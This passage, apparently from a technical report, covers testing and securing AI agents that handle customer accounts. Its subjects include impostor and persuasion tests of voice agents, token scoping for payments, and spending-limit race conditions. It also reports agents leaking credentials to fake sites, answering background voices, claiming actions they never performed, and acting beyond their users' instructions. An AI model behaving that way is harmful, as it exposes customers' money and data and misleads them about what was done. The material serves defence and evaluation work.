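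The researchers discarded 402 calls for benchmark faults. Of the remaining calls they could grade, the agent respected the verification gate in 99.0%, meaning that it used no account tool and disclosed nothing until the caller passed. It made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8%. In 44.4% of calls, it respected the gate but got the changes wrong. Success on the whole task was lower, ranging from 17.3% for the weakest system to 44.7% for Grok Voice.

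The 99.0% figure does not measure correct authentication. An agent that never verifies anybody can pass, as long as it reveals nothing and doesn't use the account tools. An agent that verified the wrong person could also pass, because the check covers the order of events and not the caller's identity. The tasks gave every simulated caller a genuine customer's identity, so they did not test impostors. And because the tools block access to an account before verification, the figure partly reflects the code and not the models' behaviour. To measure authentication, a provider needs to know the share of impostors who get in and the share of honest callers who don't.

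Callers often wrongly believed that the agent had done what they asked. Of the 2,072 calls in which they thought they had achieved their goal, 1,122 (54.2%) failed the grading. An agent could also fail by leaving out a figure it should have quoted, so not every failure was a wrong change. But a caller who hears that the supplier has recorded a payment can't see whether it recorded the right amount, or any amount. A provider that relies on satisfaction surveys will therefore miss many of these errors.

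Television noise was the hardest condition, reducing completion from 38.7% of calls with no background noise to 8.6%. Some agents mistook the broadcast for the caller's speech and answered it. This is also an authorisation problem, because verification covers the call but anyone near the phone can speak on it. A verified session may therefore receive instructions from someone who never passed a check.

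A provider has to test the whole system it plans to deploy, because a good model alone does not ensure good results. Six of the systems used the same language model, gpt-4.1-mini, and their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%.

### A test plan

The first tests need no language model. For every tool that reads or changes an account, a short program should call the tool before anyone has passed verification, and again after the session has locked. If the tool accepts an email address, the program should also try one that is not on file. The tool should reject all of these calls. The tester should also confirm that no tool accepts an account number from the model. These tests are quick and have definite results. One of them could have exposed Meta's bug if it had used the same code path as the assistant.

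The next tests are whole conversations in which another model or a person plays the caller. The callers should include both people the agent ought to serve and people it ought to refuse.

| Caller | Correct result | Failures to count |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder, one matching record | The agent makes the requested change | Refusal; needless questions |
| The same caller and request, with a namesake added | The agent asks for the detail that separates the records, then makes the change | Changing or disclosing the namesake's record |
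| Impostor who knows some of the details | The agent refuses and does not say which detail was wrong | Access; any hint about the details |
| Caller who claims an authority that the provider has not recorded | The agent gives no access and explains how to register the authority | Access based on the claim alone |
| Honest representative whose authority is on record | The agent acts within that authority | Refusal; treating her as the account holder |
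| Verified caller with another voice in the room | The agent follows only the caller, or checks with her | Acting on the other person's words |

The first two cases should differ only in the extra record. The tester should run the second case twice, once with the namesake's record before the caller's and once with it after, because the error in the same-name experiment described earlier appeared in only one of the two orders.

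To find wrong-account writes, the tester should compare the whole test database before and after each call, including the accounts of customers not involved in it. The tester also has to check what the agent said. An agent may say it has frozen a card without calling any tool, or correctly refuse a request after reading out private details. In VAmoS Bench, Meyer and colleagues graded the conversation and the tool calls together to catch both errors.

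Simulated callers need checking too. In VAmoS Energy, the caller had departed from its script in 305 of the 402 discarded calls, for example by skipping a request or supplying a figure it should have asked for. The researchers removed these calls whether the agent had passed or failed, because a caller that skips a request makes the task easier.

### Impostors in conversation

Tests should include a simulated impostor who can argue with the agent. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on security tasks, first with the agent working alone and then with a simulated user in the conversation. It has three customer-support tasks about identity. In the first, a customer presses for an urgent refund without an identity check. In the second, a customer claims that a manager has approved a change of email address. In the third, an honest customer verifies properly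 and asks for a refund. After each run, a program checks the refund log and fails the agent if it paid an unverified customer, whatever the agent told the customer.

The failure rate on the identity tasks rose from 4.0% when the agent worked alone to 16.9% when a user took part. On four tasks about leaking customer records, it rose from 5.6% to 24.9%. A provider that tests its agent only with single written requests may therefore measure a much lower failure rate than its callers will experience.

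Across all the security tasks, the rise varied widely by model, from 5.0% to 8.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.7% to 64.7% for GPT-5. Both companies have since released newer models, so these rates are more useful as a warning about test methods than as a buying guide. Adding a user also changed several things at once, including the length of the conversation, so the study cannot show how much of the rise came from persuasion. The 16.9% comes from only three identity tasks, one of which has an honest customer, so it is not a reliable estimate of the share of impostors who would succeed on a real line.

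### Honest customers and unfinished work

An agent that refuses everyone will pass every impostor test, so the table also includes an honest representative. If Rosa rings the bank about her mother's savings and the bank has already registered her power of attorney, the agent should verify her as Rosa and then serve her. If it refuses, she may learn to ring as Ines instead, and the bank will no longer know who is acting.

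Agents also mishandle private data when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) reports a joint study by the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore that tested three agents on 12 ordinary workplace and personal tasks. In one, the agent had to authenticate a customer and process a refund without revealing that the company had flagged the customer as a risk. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each agent.

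No agent was both correct and safe in every run. Between 15% and 58% of runs met every requirement, depending on the agent, the task set and the environment. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one agent handled data safely in every run in Singapore's environment but completed the work correctly in only 58% of them. In the Korean environment, the same agent was almost as safe on those tasks but completed the work correctly in only 35% of runs. These differences were visible only because safety and correctness were scored separately and the agent was tested in more than one environment.

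Baek and colleagues also didn't count an agent as safe when it had merely failed. If an agent never sent an email, for example, they marked the question of whether the email leaked anything "not applicable". They marked 19.1% of the safety questions this way for one agent on one set of tasks. A provider should count its own tests in the same way. If a call drops before an impostor has answered any questions, the test doesn't show whether the agent would have let the impostor in.

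### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent faces 300 impostors in testing and lets none of them in. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

A system with zero failures in 300 trials could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. If 2,000 impostors rang in a year, 20 of them would get into an account at that rate. A system that fails once in 200 attempts would have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials.

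For zero failures in n trials, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a provider that wants to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The provider should do this calculation separately for each kind of case, because 300 calls from ordinary account holders without a failure provide no evidence about impostors.

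The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same script usually aren't. Suppose a tester writes 30 impostor scripts and runs each ten times. If a script always gives the same result, the 300 runs contain only 30 separate trials, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Results from DUMA-Bench show this kind of clustering. In a part of the study that used fewer models, agents passed 94.6% of single runs on the identity tasks. If each run had been independent with that same chance of success, they would have passed five in a row about 76% of the time (0.946⁵). Aleksandrov and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 87.0%, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in particular combinations of model and task. Repeating a script is still worthwhile because some errors appear only occasionally, but a tester who can make more calls will usually learn more from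 new scripts.

The calculation also assumes that future calls will resemble the test calls, which fits accidents better than attacks. Misheard digits and shared names turn up at a fairly steady rate, so a sample can measure how often they occur. A thief, however, looks for one request that works and then repeats it. Meta's assistant could have handled thousands of honest recovery requests correctly even though it lacked the necessary check. To test for impostors, the tester should therefore try to find every route they could take to an account and confirm that the code blocks it, and use the conversation tests to look for routes that nobody had thought of.

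The provider should repeat the conversation tests whenever it changes the model, even if the prompt and tools stay the same. The tool tests don't depend on the model, but the provider should repeat them whenever it adds a tool, changes the code or gives the agent a new way to reach an account.

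## Issuing credentials limited to one account and one task

When a provider runs both the agent and the server behind it, the server can fix the account for the whole session. A customer's agent runs on someone else's computer, so the bank has to put the limits into the credential it issues and check them when the agent presents it. Suppose Rosa's agent is paying her £90 electricity bill from the account she holds with Tom. Tom has topped up the account to cover the bill, and its terms let either holder pay alone. The credential should allow one payment from the joint account and nothing else.

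### Granting access without a password

In an example from South and colleagues, a traveller uses OAuth 2.0 to let a calendar service read an itinerary from an airline without sharing a password. Rosa's bank runs an authorisation server, which handles logins and issues access tokens, and a payment server, which accepts the tokens and moves money. The usual OAuth flow has seven steps.

1. The agent's app generates a random secret and computes a hash of it, a fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the secret. It then opens the bank's authorisation page in Rosa's browser and passes along its own identifier, the access it wants and the hash.
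2. Rosa logs in on the bank's page. The app never sees her password.
3. The bank shows her which app is asking and what access it wants, and she approves.
4. The bank sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code that works once.
5. The app sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorisation server. The server hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 1, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
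6. The server gives the app an access token, which typically expires within minutes or hours.
7. The app presents the token with each request. The payment server checks who issued it, which server it is for, whether it has expired and what it allows.

The bank can later cancel this app's token without making Rosa change her password. According to South, the developers of the Model Context Protocol, the leading method for connecting language models to outside tools, have chosen OAuth 2.1, a newer version of this flow that requires the secret in step 1.

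### A scope names a kind of access

In step 1, the app usually describes the access it wants with a scope such as `payments`, which doesn't specify an account, payee or amount. According to a draft from the IETF (2022), the body that publishes most internet standards, a scope can express a request to read someone's profile but not one to "transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A".

Rosa's login covers the joint account and Ines's savings. If the bank issues a token with the scope `payments`, nothing in the token stops the agent from paying anyone from either account. The bank could ask Rosa to choose an account on the consent page and could store her choice in its own records, but the limit would then apply only if the payment server looked up that choice.

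Zhou and Zhang offer a way to test whether a credential is narrow enough. Let P be the set of actions the customer approved, and let E be the set of actions that the credential and the checks behind it allow. In simplified form, their condition is

E ⊆ P.

Here P contains one payment of £90. With the `payments` scope and no other check, E contains every payment Rosa could make, including payments from her mother's savings. The token fails the test even if the server checks it correctly.

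### Additions that narrow the grant

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023; RFC 9396) defines a parameter called `authorization_details`, which lets the app make a more precise request using structured data. Each entry has a type, such as a payment, and the type determines which other fields it can have, such as a payee and an amount. The bank can show these details to Rosa on the consent page and then put them in the token.

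The details don't identify the agent. Token exchange, which Jones and colleagues standardised in RFC 8693, can add the agent's identity. The app sends the authorisation server one token representing Rosa and another representing the agent, and receives a new token that identifies both. Rosa appears in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field.

Naming the agent in a token doesn't stop a thief from using a copy of it. RFC 9449, known as DPoP, addresses this by tying the token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent keeps the private key, and the bank puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the agent signs a short proof with the private key that includes the web address, the time and a unique number. The bank checks the signature against the fingerprint, so a thief needs the private key as well as the token. South notes that FAPI, the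 OpenID Foundation's security profile for services such as bank transfers, requires tokens to be tied to their holder by DPoP or a certificate.

A key can't show that the agent is behaving properly. Malicious code running inside a legitimate agent can use the agent's key too, as Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provable Authority*, which describes a payment-authorisation protocol from their company, ChainIT.

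Rosa also needs to know which agent she is approving. The ordinary consent page names the app, but one app may host several agents. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) proposes adding the agent's identifier to the request in step 1, so that the consent page can name the agent. The authorisation server would tie the one-time code to the user, the app and the agent. In step 5, the app would also have to present a token proving the agent's identity, and the server would refuse the request unless the user had approved that agent.

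A bank that adopted this design would have to make it stricter. Senarath's text recommends what the consent page should show but makes the page optional. The sample token carries broad scopes for email and a calendar, so a payment token would still need structured details specifying the account and amount.

The proposal has not become a standard. The IETF lists its last version, by Thilina (Senarath's first name) and Dissanayaka (2025), as an individual draft. It dates from August 2025 and had expired by February 2026. A competing proposal, Rosenberg and White's *AAuth* (2025), expired in April 2026. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone updates them, so expiry doesn't mean that anyone rejected the idea. But a bank issuing tokens to agents now can't treat either draft as a settled standard.

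### Rosa's token, field by field

The published standards are enough to build a narrow token for Rosa's payment. Decoded, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "sub": "rosa-2291",
  "act": { "sub": "budget-agent-7" },
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" },
  "exp": 1796472600,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "bill_payment",
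    "capacity": "joint_holder",
    "from_account": "joint-4471",
    "to_account": "supplier-0093",
    "reference": "40718263",
    "amount": { "currency": "GBP", "value": "90.00" },
    "max_payments": 1
  }]
}
```

| Field | Meaning for this payment |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The bank's authorisation server issued the token |
| `aud` | Only the bank's payment server should accept it |
| `sub` | Rosa gave the authority |
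| `act` | Her budgeting agent is using it |
| `cnf` | The agent must prove that it holds the matching private key |
| `exp` | The token expires at 12:10 GMT on 5 December 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `type` | The agent may pay a bill |
| `capacity` | Rosa is acting as a joint account holder, not as Ines's attorney |
| `from_account` | The money must come from the joint account |
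| `to_account` | The money must go to the electricity supplier's bank account |
| `reference` | The payment is for Rosa's account at the supplier |
| `amount` | The payment must be exactly £90 |
| `max_payments` | The agent may make one payment |

The fields from `iss` to `exp` have standard names. Inside `authorization_details`, only `type` is required. The bank defines the other fields, and the names here are invented for the example.

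A field limits the agent only if the payment server checks it against the actual payment instruction. If the agent presents this token but asks to pay from the savings account, the server must detect the mismatch and refuse. Most of these checks are simple, but the token doesn't change after a payment, so the server can enforce `max_payments` only by keeping a record of which tokens have already been used for a payment.

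If the server enforces every field, E contains only the payment Rosa approved. But if the supplier corrects the bill to £94, the agent has to ask her for approval again. A bank could write "up to £100" in the token instead, which would save Rosa that interruption but also let the agent overpay by £10.

### Grants that the customer signs

In OAuth, the bank issues the token after Rosa approves it. South and colleagues propose that the customer sign the permission herself. Rosa would first log in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is, and register her agent there. The agent would then carry three tokens. Rosa's ID token identifies her, and the agent's ID token identifies the software and can describe its abilities and limitations. The delegation token, which Rosa signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a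 company can check whether she has withdrawn it.

Any company that trusts the identity provider can check these tokens, so Rosa's agent could use the same kind of credential when it asks the electricity supplier to explain the bill. Each company still has to check its own records to see what rights Rosa has over the account, because her signature proves only that she delegated something.

South and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to sign in separately for each company, as they do when they set up a new email program. They also note that the identity provider can see which companies each agent deals with, and could use this to build a profile of the agent's user.

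The delegation token also needs limits that software can enforce. South and colleagues think plain-language instructions are too ambiguous for this. They suggest having a language model turn the user's instruction into structured rules, which the user checks before they take effect. Rosa might write "pay the electricity bill, but don't touch Mum's savings" and then see a rule that allows payment only from the joint account. They accept that people will miss some translation errors, especially in long rules. They recommend limiting which resources an agent can reach, because accounts are easier to list than all the tasks an agent might attempt.

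Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also uses signed grants, called mandates, for purchases. As South describes it, an intent mandate records the user's general instruction, and a cart mandate records approval of a specific purchase. The agent can create the cart mandate itself if the user has authorised the task in advance and the purchase exactly meets the intent mandate's conditions.

For example, Rosa might sign an intent mandate to pay her electricity bill each month, up to £100. The agent could then approve a £90 bill without asking her, but a £104 bill would need her approval. If only the agent checks that each bill meets the conditions, the cart mandate records the agent's opinion and gives Rosa no further protection. The company that processes the payment should therefore compare the two mandates in ordinary code.

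### Both sets of rights

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group, distinguishes the rights an agent has of its own from those it uses on someone's behalf. When an agent acts for a user, every service along the way should check both the agent's scope and the user's, even if the token is precise.

In the guide's example, an invoice agent may make a payment only if it is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

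This rule allows an action only if it falls in the intersection of the two sets of rights. Allowing actions found in either set would recreate the confused deputy problem.

Rosa's case shows why two sets aren't enough. Suppose the bank lets her agent pay registered utility companies up to £100 from any account its user can use. Both sets then include paying the supplier from Ines's savings, so the bank also has to apply the specific grant. If U is what Rosa may do, A is what the agent may do and G is what she granted for this task, then the agent may do only what is in

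U ∩ A ∩ G.

G includes payment from the joint account but not the savings, so the intersection excludes the savings too. Blackburn and colleagues apply the rule this way in their protocol, which also includes limits such as budget and time. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* states the same principle, that delegation can only narrow authority.

The bank should check Rosa's rights when the request arrives, because they may have changed since it issued the token. If the bank removes her from the joint account five minutes after issuing it, the payment server should refuse the token even though it is still genuine and unexpired.

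### Two payments at the same moment

A spending limit can fail even when every token is valid and the server checks every amount. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend $200 a month. The agent has spent nothing so far and submits two $150 payments at the same time, perhaps because it split a list of bills between two helpers.

| Step | First payment | Second payment | Remaining limit on record |
|---|---|---|---|
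| 1 | The server reads $200 | | $200 |
| 2 | | The server reads $200 | $200 |
| 3 | $150 is within $200, so it passes | $150 is within $200, so it passes | $200 |
| 4 | The server pays and records $200 − $150 | | $50 |
| 5 | | The server pays and records $200 − $150 | $50 |

The agent has now spent $300 against a $200 limit. The record is also wrong, because the second update overwrote the first, so the server would let the agent spend another $50. Checking more carefully at step 3 wouldn't help, since both checks used the figure on record at the time.

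The solution, as noted earlier, is to check the limit and reserve the money in a single step before paying:

```
reserve(grant, payment_id, amount):
    as one indivisible step:
        if payment_id already has a reservation:
            return "already reserved"
        if grant.remaining < amount:
            return "refused"
        grant.remaining = grant.remaining - amount
        save the reservation under payment_id
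        return "reserved"
```

Now the first payment reserves $150 and leaves $50. The second is also for $150, so the server refuses it before any money moves. The database handles the requests one at a time, so it doesn't matter which arrives first. If the first payment definitely fails, the server returns its $150 to the limit.

Blackburn and colleagues build their protocol around this step. In their example, a company's purchasing agent proposes two $4,000 payments with $5,000 left in its monthly limit. The system reserves part of the limit for only one of them, then issues a credential that works once, for that payment alone, and expires within seconds or minutes.

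The credential contains a hash of the payment's details, including the payer, payee, amount and currency. Just before sending the payment, the software computes the hash again from the actual instruction. If someone has changed the payee's bank account since the approval, the hashes differ and the software stops the payment. The check would catch a change to any hashed field, including fields that developers might forget to compare in a simpler check.

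*Provable Authority* is a company's account of its own design and includes no test results, so it isn't evidence of how well the whole system works in practice. But the reservation doesn't depend on the rest of the protocol. Zhou and Zhang describe it as well established in other kinds of software, and a bank could add it to an ordinary payment server.

Timeouts are harder to handle because when the payment network doesn't respond, the payment may or may not have gone through. Returning the money to the limit could let the agent overspend, so the server should keep the reservation until it confirms the outcome. Blackburn and colleagues require their software to check the payment's status with the network before trying again.

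Zhou and Zhang point out that ordinary software repeats a failed request with the same identifier, which lets the server recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan before it learns whether the first request succeeded, such as using a different tool or making two smaller payments. Suppose an agent has a £200 limit and a £90 payment times out. If it tries again under a new identifier, the server reserves another £90 from the remaining £110, and the agent may pay the bill twice without exceeding its limit.

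A provider can reduce this risk by basing the identifier on the bill instead of the attempt. If the identifier combines the supplier's account with the bill number, a second attempt will match the first even if the agent uses a different tool. The server, not the model, should create the identifier. For bills paid in instalments, the server would need to track how much the customer has already paid.

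A bank can count only the payments it sees, so if a customer gives an agent $200 a month to spend across accounts at two banks, neither bank can enforce the total. She could give each bank its own limit of $100, or use a payment service that handles both accounts.

### Correct credentials for the wrong payment

A valid token proves what the customer granted, but not that the agent understood what she wanted, because the agent or its app writes the payment details. Suppose Rosa's inbox contains two electricity bills and the agent picks last month's, which she has already paid. It asks the bank for a token to pay that bill, and Rosa approves it without noticing the date. Every later check succeeds because the payment matches the one account, one payee and one amount in the token, even though they were set for the wrong bill.

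South traces this problem to how people instruct agents. When a customer fills in a payment form, her entries clearly record what she meant. An agent may have to infer the same information from a spoken request, a photograph of an invoice or a long email thread. If Rosa has approved a mistake made at this stage, the formal test E ⊆ P can't detect it, because the wrong payment is then in P.

A fraudster can exploit the same gap by sending a false bill. Blackburn and colleagues list, among the risks their protocol doesn't remove, that an authorised person may approve a payment after being deceived about the invoice or the payee. A narrower token still limits the loss. A fraudster who gets the £90 token approved receives £90, but one who gains control of an agent with a general `payments` token may be able to empty both accounts.

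The bank can catch some of these errors by comparing the request with information that didn't come from the agent. It might check the supplier's bank account against earlier payments, or ask why Rosa is paying a bill with the same reference again. It can also show the payee, account and amount in plain words on the consent page, so she has a fair chance of spotting a mistake.

### When one agent hands the task to another

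Rosa's budgeting agent might pass the payment to a second agent that specialises in bills. With token exchange, the budgeting agent asks the bank's authorisation server to issue a new token for the second agent. The server should ensure that the new token grants no more than the old one. The account must be the same, the amount no larger and the expiry no later.

Comparing amounts is easy, but comparing other limits requires knowledge of the business. If the first token allows payments to "energy suppliers" and the second names a particular company, the server needs a list of energy suppliers to tell whether the second token is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) notes that there is no general way to order permissions from broad to narrow, so each field has to define its own ordering.

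The new token can record the chain by placing one `act` field inside another. The outer field names the agent now acting, and the inner field names the agent that passed on the work. But under Jones and colleagues' standard, the inner names are for information only, and services must not use them when deciding whether to allow a request. A payment server that follows the standard will therefore check the second agent's request against the user, the current agent and the token's other limits. The history will help an investigator later, but it won't stop a payment that falls outside the original grant.

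The original grant can also get lost when the chain crosses between companies. South notes that tracing every step back to the user is harder when the agents' organisations have separate identity systems. Kalyanasundaram warns of systems that establish the user's consent at the first step and silently assume it afterwards. To guard against this, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends that organisations limit the length of chains and that each gateway pass on a restricted token, never the one it received.

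Some token designs let an agent narrow a credential without contacting the bank. South describes two, Macaroons and Biscuits. The holder of a Macaroon adds a restriction and computes a new signature from the old one, so the next holder can add further restrictions but can't remove any. This avoids the delay of asking a server at each step. However, the bank may not know which agents hold copies, which makes it harder to withdraw the authority.

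The helpers also have to share one limit after the handover, because two helpers with separate £90 tokens could spend £180. Every token in the chain should therefore carry an identifier for Rosa's original grant, and the bank should reserve every payment against that grant's remaining limit.

### Extending existing standards or writing new ones

Kalyanasundaram argues that the industry should extend OAuth and related standards, and add new mechanisms only when the existing ones can't meet a need. Companies already use these standards, security specialists have spent years finding their weaknesses, and products from different suppliers can work together. Kalyanasundaram and Senarath both work for WSO2, but the Coalition for Secure AI also advises against building separate identity systems for agents.

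Recent proposals also follow this approach. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines consent for a particular agent, key-bound tokens and token exchange without adding any new token fields or server addresses. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover chains of agents and work across companies. Both are still drafts, and the number of competing proposals is a problem for a bank that has to choose one.

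Ibrahim and Li argue that a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it, but an agent's plans and circumstances keep changing, and that chains of agents require cumbersome nested tokens. They propose instead storing users, agents, permissions and delegations as a live graph. A request succeeds only if the graph contains a path of delegation to the agent from a user who has the right to make the request, and the agent is working in a context that covers the resource.

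In one example, a user called Bob can view a certain folder and delegates to an agent for an hour. The agent can also view the folder while it has an active session in the folder's part of the organisation. If the hour ends or someone removes the session, the path that grants access breaks and the agent loses access at the next check, without anyone having to find and cancel a token.

This is an advantage for long tasks, but a bank using OAuth already gets much of the same benefit if it looks up Rosa's current rights at each request, and a token that lasts ten minutes has little time to become outdated. Ibrahim and Li also designed their system to work on top of a company's existing access rules. Their basic model has no general way to count, so a monthly spending limit would still need a separate reservation system.

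The better choice depends on how many organisations are involved. South concludes that existing standards work well when an agent acts within one organisation's systems while its user is present, and less well when it works alone for long periods, crosses between organisations or serves several people at once. Rosa's payment is close to the simple case because one bank holds the account, checks her identity, issues the token and makes the payment. The bank can therefore enforce every limit with existing standards and would gain little by waiting for a new protocol.

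RFC 9396 leaves each bank to design its own payment fields, which makes the agent developer's task harder. One bank may call the source of the money `from_account` and another `debtor`, and the standard gives a program no way to find out which name a bank uses. An IETF draft (2026) would let servers publish machine-readable descriptions of the fields they accept and, when they refuse a request, reply with the details the agent needs to ask for. Until banks adopt something like this or agree on common fields, developers will have to write separate code for each bank, and may be tempted to ask for a broad `payments` scope wherever a bank still offers one.

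## Admitting a customer's own agent to a bank account

Rosa's £90 token is useful only if her bank issues tokens to agents and her agent asks for one. If she gives the agent her password instead, it can reach the same account without any of the token's limits. Her bank has to decide whether to allow this, often without knowing that an agent is using the account.

### Three routes to an account

The Financial Data Exchange (FDX) writes the technical standards that many North American banks and apps use to share data with a customer's permission. Its April 2026 brief, *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards*, describes three roles an agent can play in reaching an account.

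An agent may use a company's credentials for an API, a channel that a bank provides for programs instead of people. Suppose Rosa's budgeting app used a fixed script to collect her transactions every night. The company that makes the app replaces the script with an agent that decides which accounts to query and how far back to look. The agent uses the company's existing credentials, so the bank sees the same caller as before. If the company also has permission to make payments, the agent may now be deciding when to make them.

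An agent may instead manage a customer's consents. Rosa connects the budgeting app herself and lets an assistant manage the connection. When the app later requests access to her investment accounts too, the assistant approves. The bank receives a properly completed consent and can't tell that no person read the consent screen.

The agent may instead log in with Rosa's password and read the pages the bank designed for her. FDX notes that in this case there may be no company to hold responsible, because the agent can run on the customer's own device.

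| Role | What the bank can see | What the grant lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Working under a company's API credentials | The company, the customer's consent and each request | The agent, and a limit on payments unless the token sets one |
| Managing consents | A completed consent in the customer's name | A decision by that person, and a firm end date if the agent can renew its own authority |
| Logging in with the customer's password | A session that may look exactly like the customer's | The agent, account, permitted actions, limit and period |

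One agent can play more than one of these roles in a single session. It might check balances through an API, then log in with the customer's password to do something the API doesn't offer.

### What banks reported in October 2026

Several banks announced restrictions on outside agents in mid-October. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said on an earnings call on 13 October that the bank would not admit "just any outside agent" (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). Citi doesn't let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions, and Bank of America is limiting their access to consumer deposits (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

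Mills then reported on 22 October that agents were already inside accounts. She named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk. Some agents had contacted call centres, and some had attempted actions that appeared independent of the user's instructions. Banks were also planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access quickly if something went badly wrong.

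Unnamed people are the only sources for what the agents did, and Mills's report describes no particular customer, payment or loss. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) notes that the report doesn't identify which of the named banks knew of unauthorised access, and that Reuters had not independently confirmed the report. Morgan Stanley told Mills that it had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, although her sources said it had begun to block third-party agents.

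The claim that agents ignored their instructions is the weakest part of the story. Many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so they can't be sure that the agent went beyond what the customer asked. The claim that customers shared passwords is easier to believe. Mills told CBS News in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that password sharing explained many of the cases.

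Mills does not say how many agents are involved. According to 张's *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*, a Chinese report that draws on the *Financial Times*, bank executives have spoken to Federal Reserve supervisors about rapid growth in customers' use of agents for financial transactions. Industry concern rose after Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September.

The number of AI agents trying to access customer accounts may still be small. Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, receives a daily count of the agents it has blocked and said "it's not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The count excludes any agents that Schwab does not detect.

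### Why bot detection can't recognise an invitation

Bot detection looks for signs that software is operating a session, such as unusually fast or regular clicks. A customer's assistant and a thief's program may both show these signs. FDX gives the example of a bank that sees a sudden rise in sessions that log in, open the transaction history and export it. Some of these sessions come from assistants that customers have authorised and others come from unauthorised scrapers, but the bank has no standard way to distinguish them.

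A better detector would not solve this. Suppose a bank correctly identifies 10,000 automated sessions, of which customers invited 9,900. If it blocks them all, it stops 100 intruders and turns away 9,900 invited agents. To do better, it needs a signal that is more common in one group than in the other:

odds of invitation after the signal = odds before × P(signal | invited) / P(signal | intruder).

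If intruders with stolen passwords use the same commercial assistant as the customers, its clicks look the same in both cases. Its internet address also looks the same if the assistant runs on its maker's servers. The ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 whatever the bank measures about the software.

A bank may not detect an agent that runs on the customer's own computer, because the agent uses her device, internet address and login. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his bank's systems could tell them apart from him.

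The bank can still monitor activity in the session. A large payment to a new payee deserves a check whether a person or a program requests it. But checking payments won't reveal an intruder who only reads the account, and whose activity may not look unusual.

### What agent identification adds

If software can't recognise an invited agent from its behaviour, the agent has to identify itself. FDX separates three things a bank might want to know: which application is acting and who operates it, which language model it uses, and whom it acts for. Companies now sell "know your agent" products, named after the know-your-customer checks that banks run on people. FDX finds that most of this market focuses more on the application than on the customer who authorised it.

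Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare is developing, is one way to identify the application. The operator signs the agent's web requests with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. A bank could then recognise a known operator's agents, apply its own rules to them and block them all if the operator had a security failure.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the customer authorised the agent. A thief could open an account with a reputable assistant and give it a customer's stolen password. The assistant's operator would sign the requests, and the bank would correctly conclude that they came from that operator. To prevent this, the customer has to prove her identity to the bank and register her agent, and the operator has to give each user's agent a separate identifier. The bank can then refuse the thief's agent, even though it is the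 same product.

Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, spoke alongside Ward and listed four things for a bank to confirm: that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission to act, and that the customer meant the agent to do what it did. Registration helps confirm the first two, and a narrow token records the permission. Neither proves what the customer meant, so an agent with valid credentials can still pay the wrong month's bill.

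Knowing which model an agent uses is less useful for deciding whether to admit the agent, because the operator can change the model at any time. But models differ greatly in how well they protect a password.

### Agents that give passwords to the wrong site

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would give account details to fake websites. The researchers invented 15 services, including banks, and gave each agent the login and personal details of a made-up user. Each fake site had one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled address, another company's address or an unencrypted connection. Each fake site had a matching genuine one, so the researchers could also detect agents that protected the password by never logging in anywhere.

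In one setting, with 256 fake and 256 genuine cases, the user gave the agent a link and told it to log in. In another, with 128 of each, the user asked it only to sort an inbox, and one of the emails asked for account details. The researchers recorded what the agent submitted, not what it said it had done. The table shows averages over three runs. A leak means that the agent sent any of the user's details to the fake site, and a missed task means that it submitted nothing to a genuine one.

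| Model | Told to log in: leaks | Told to log in: missed tasks | Sorting email: leaks | Sorting email: missed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
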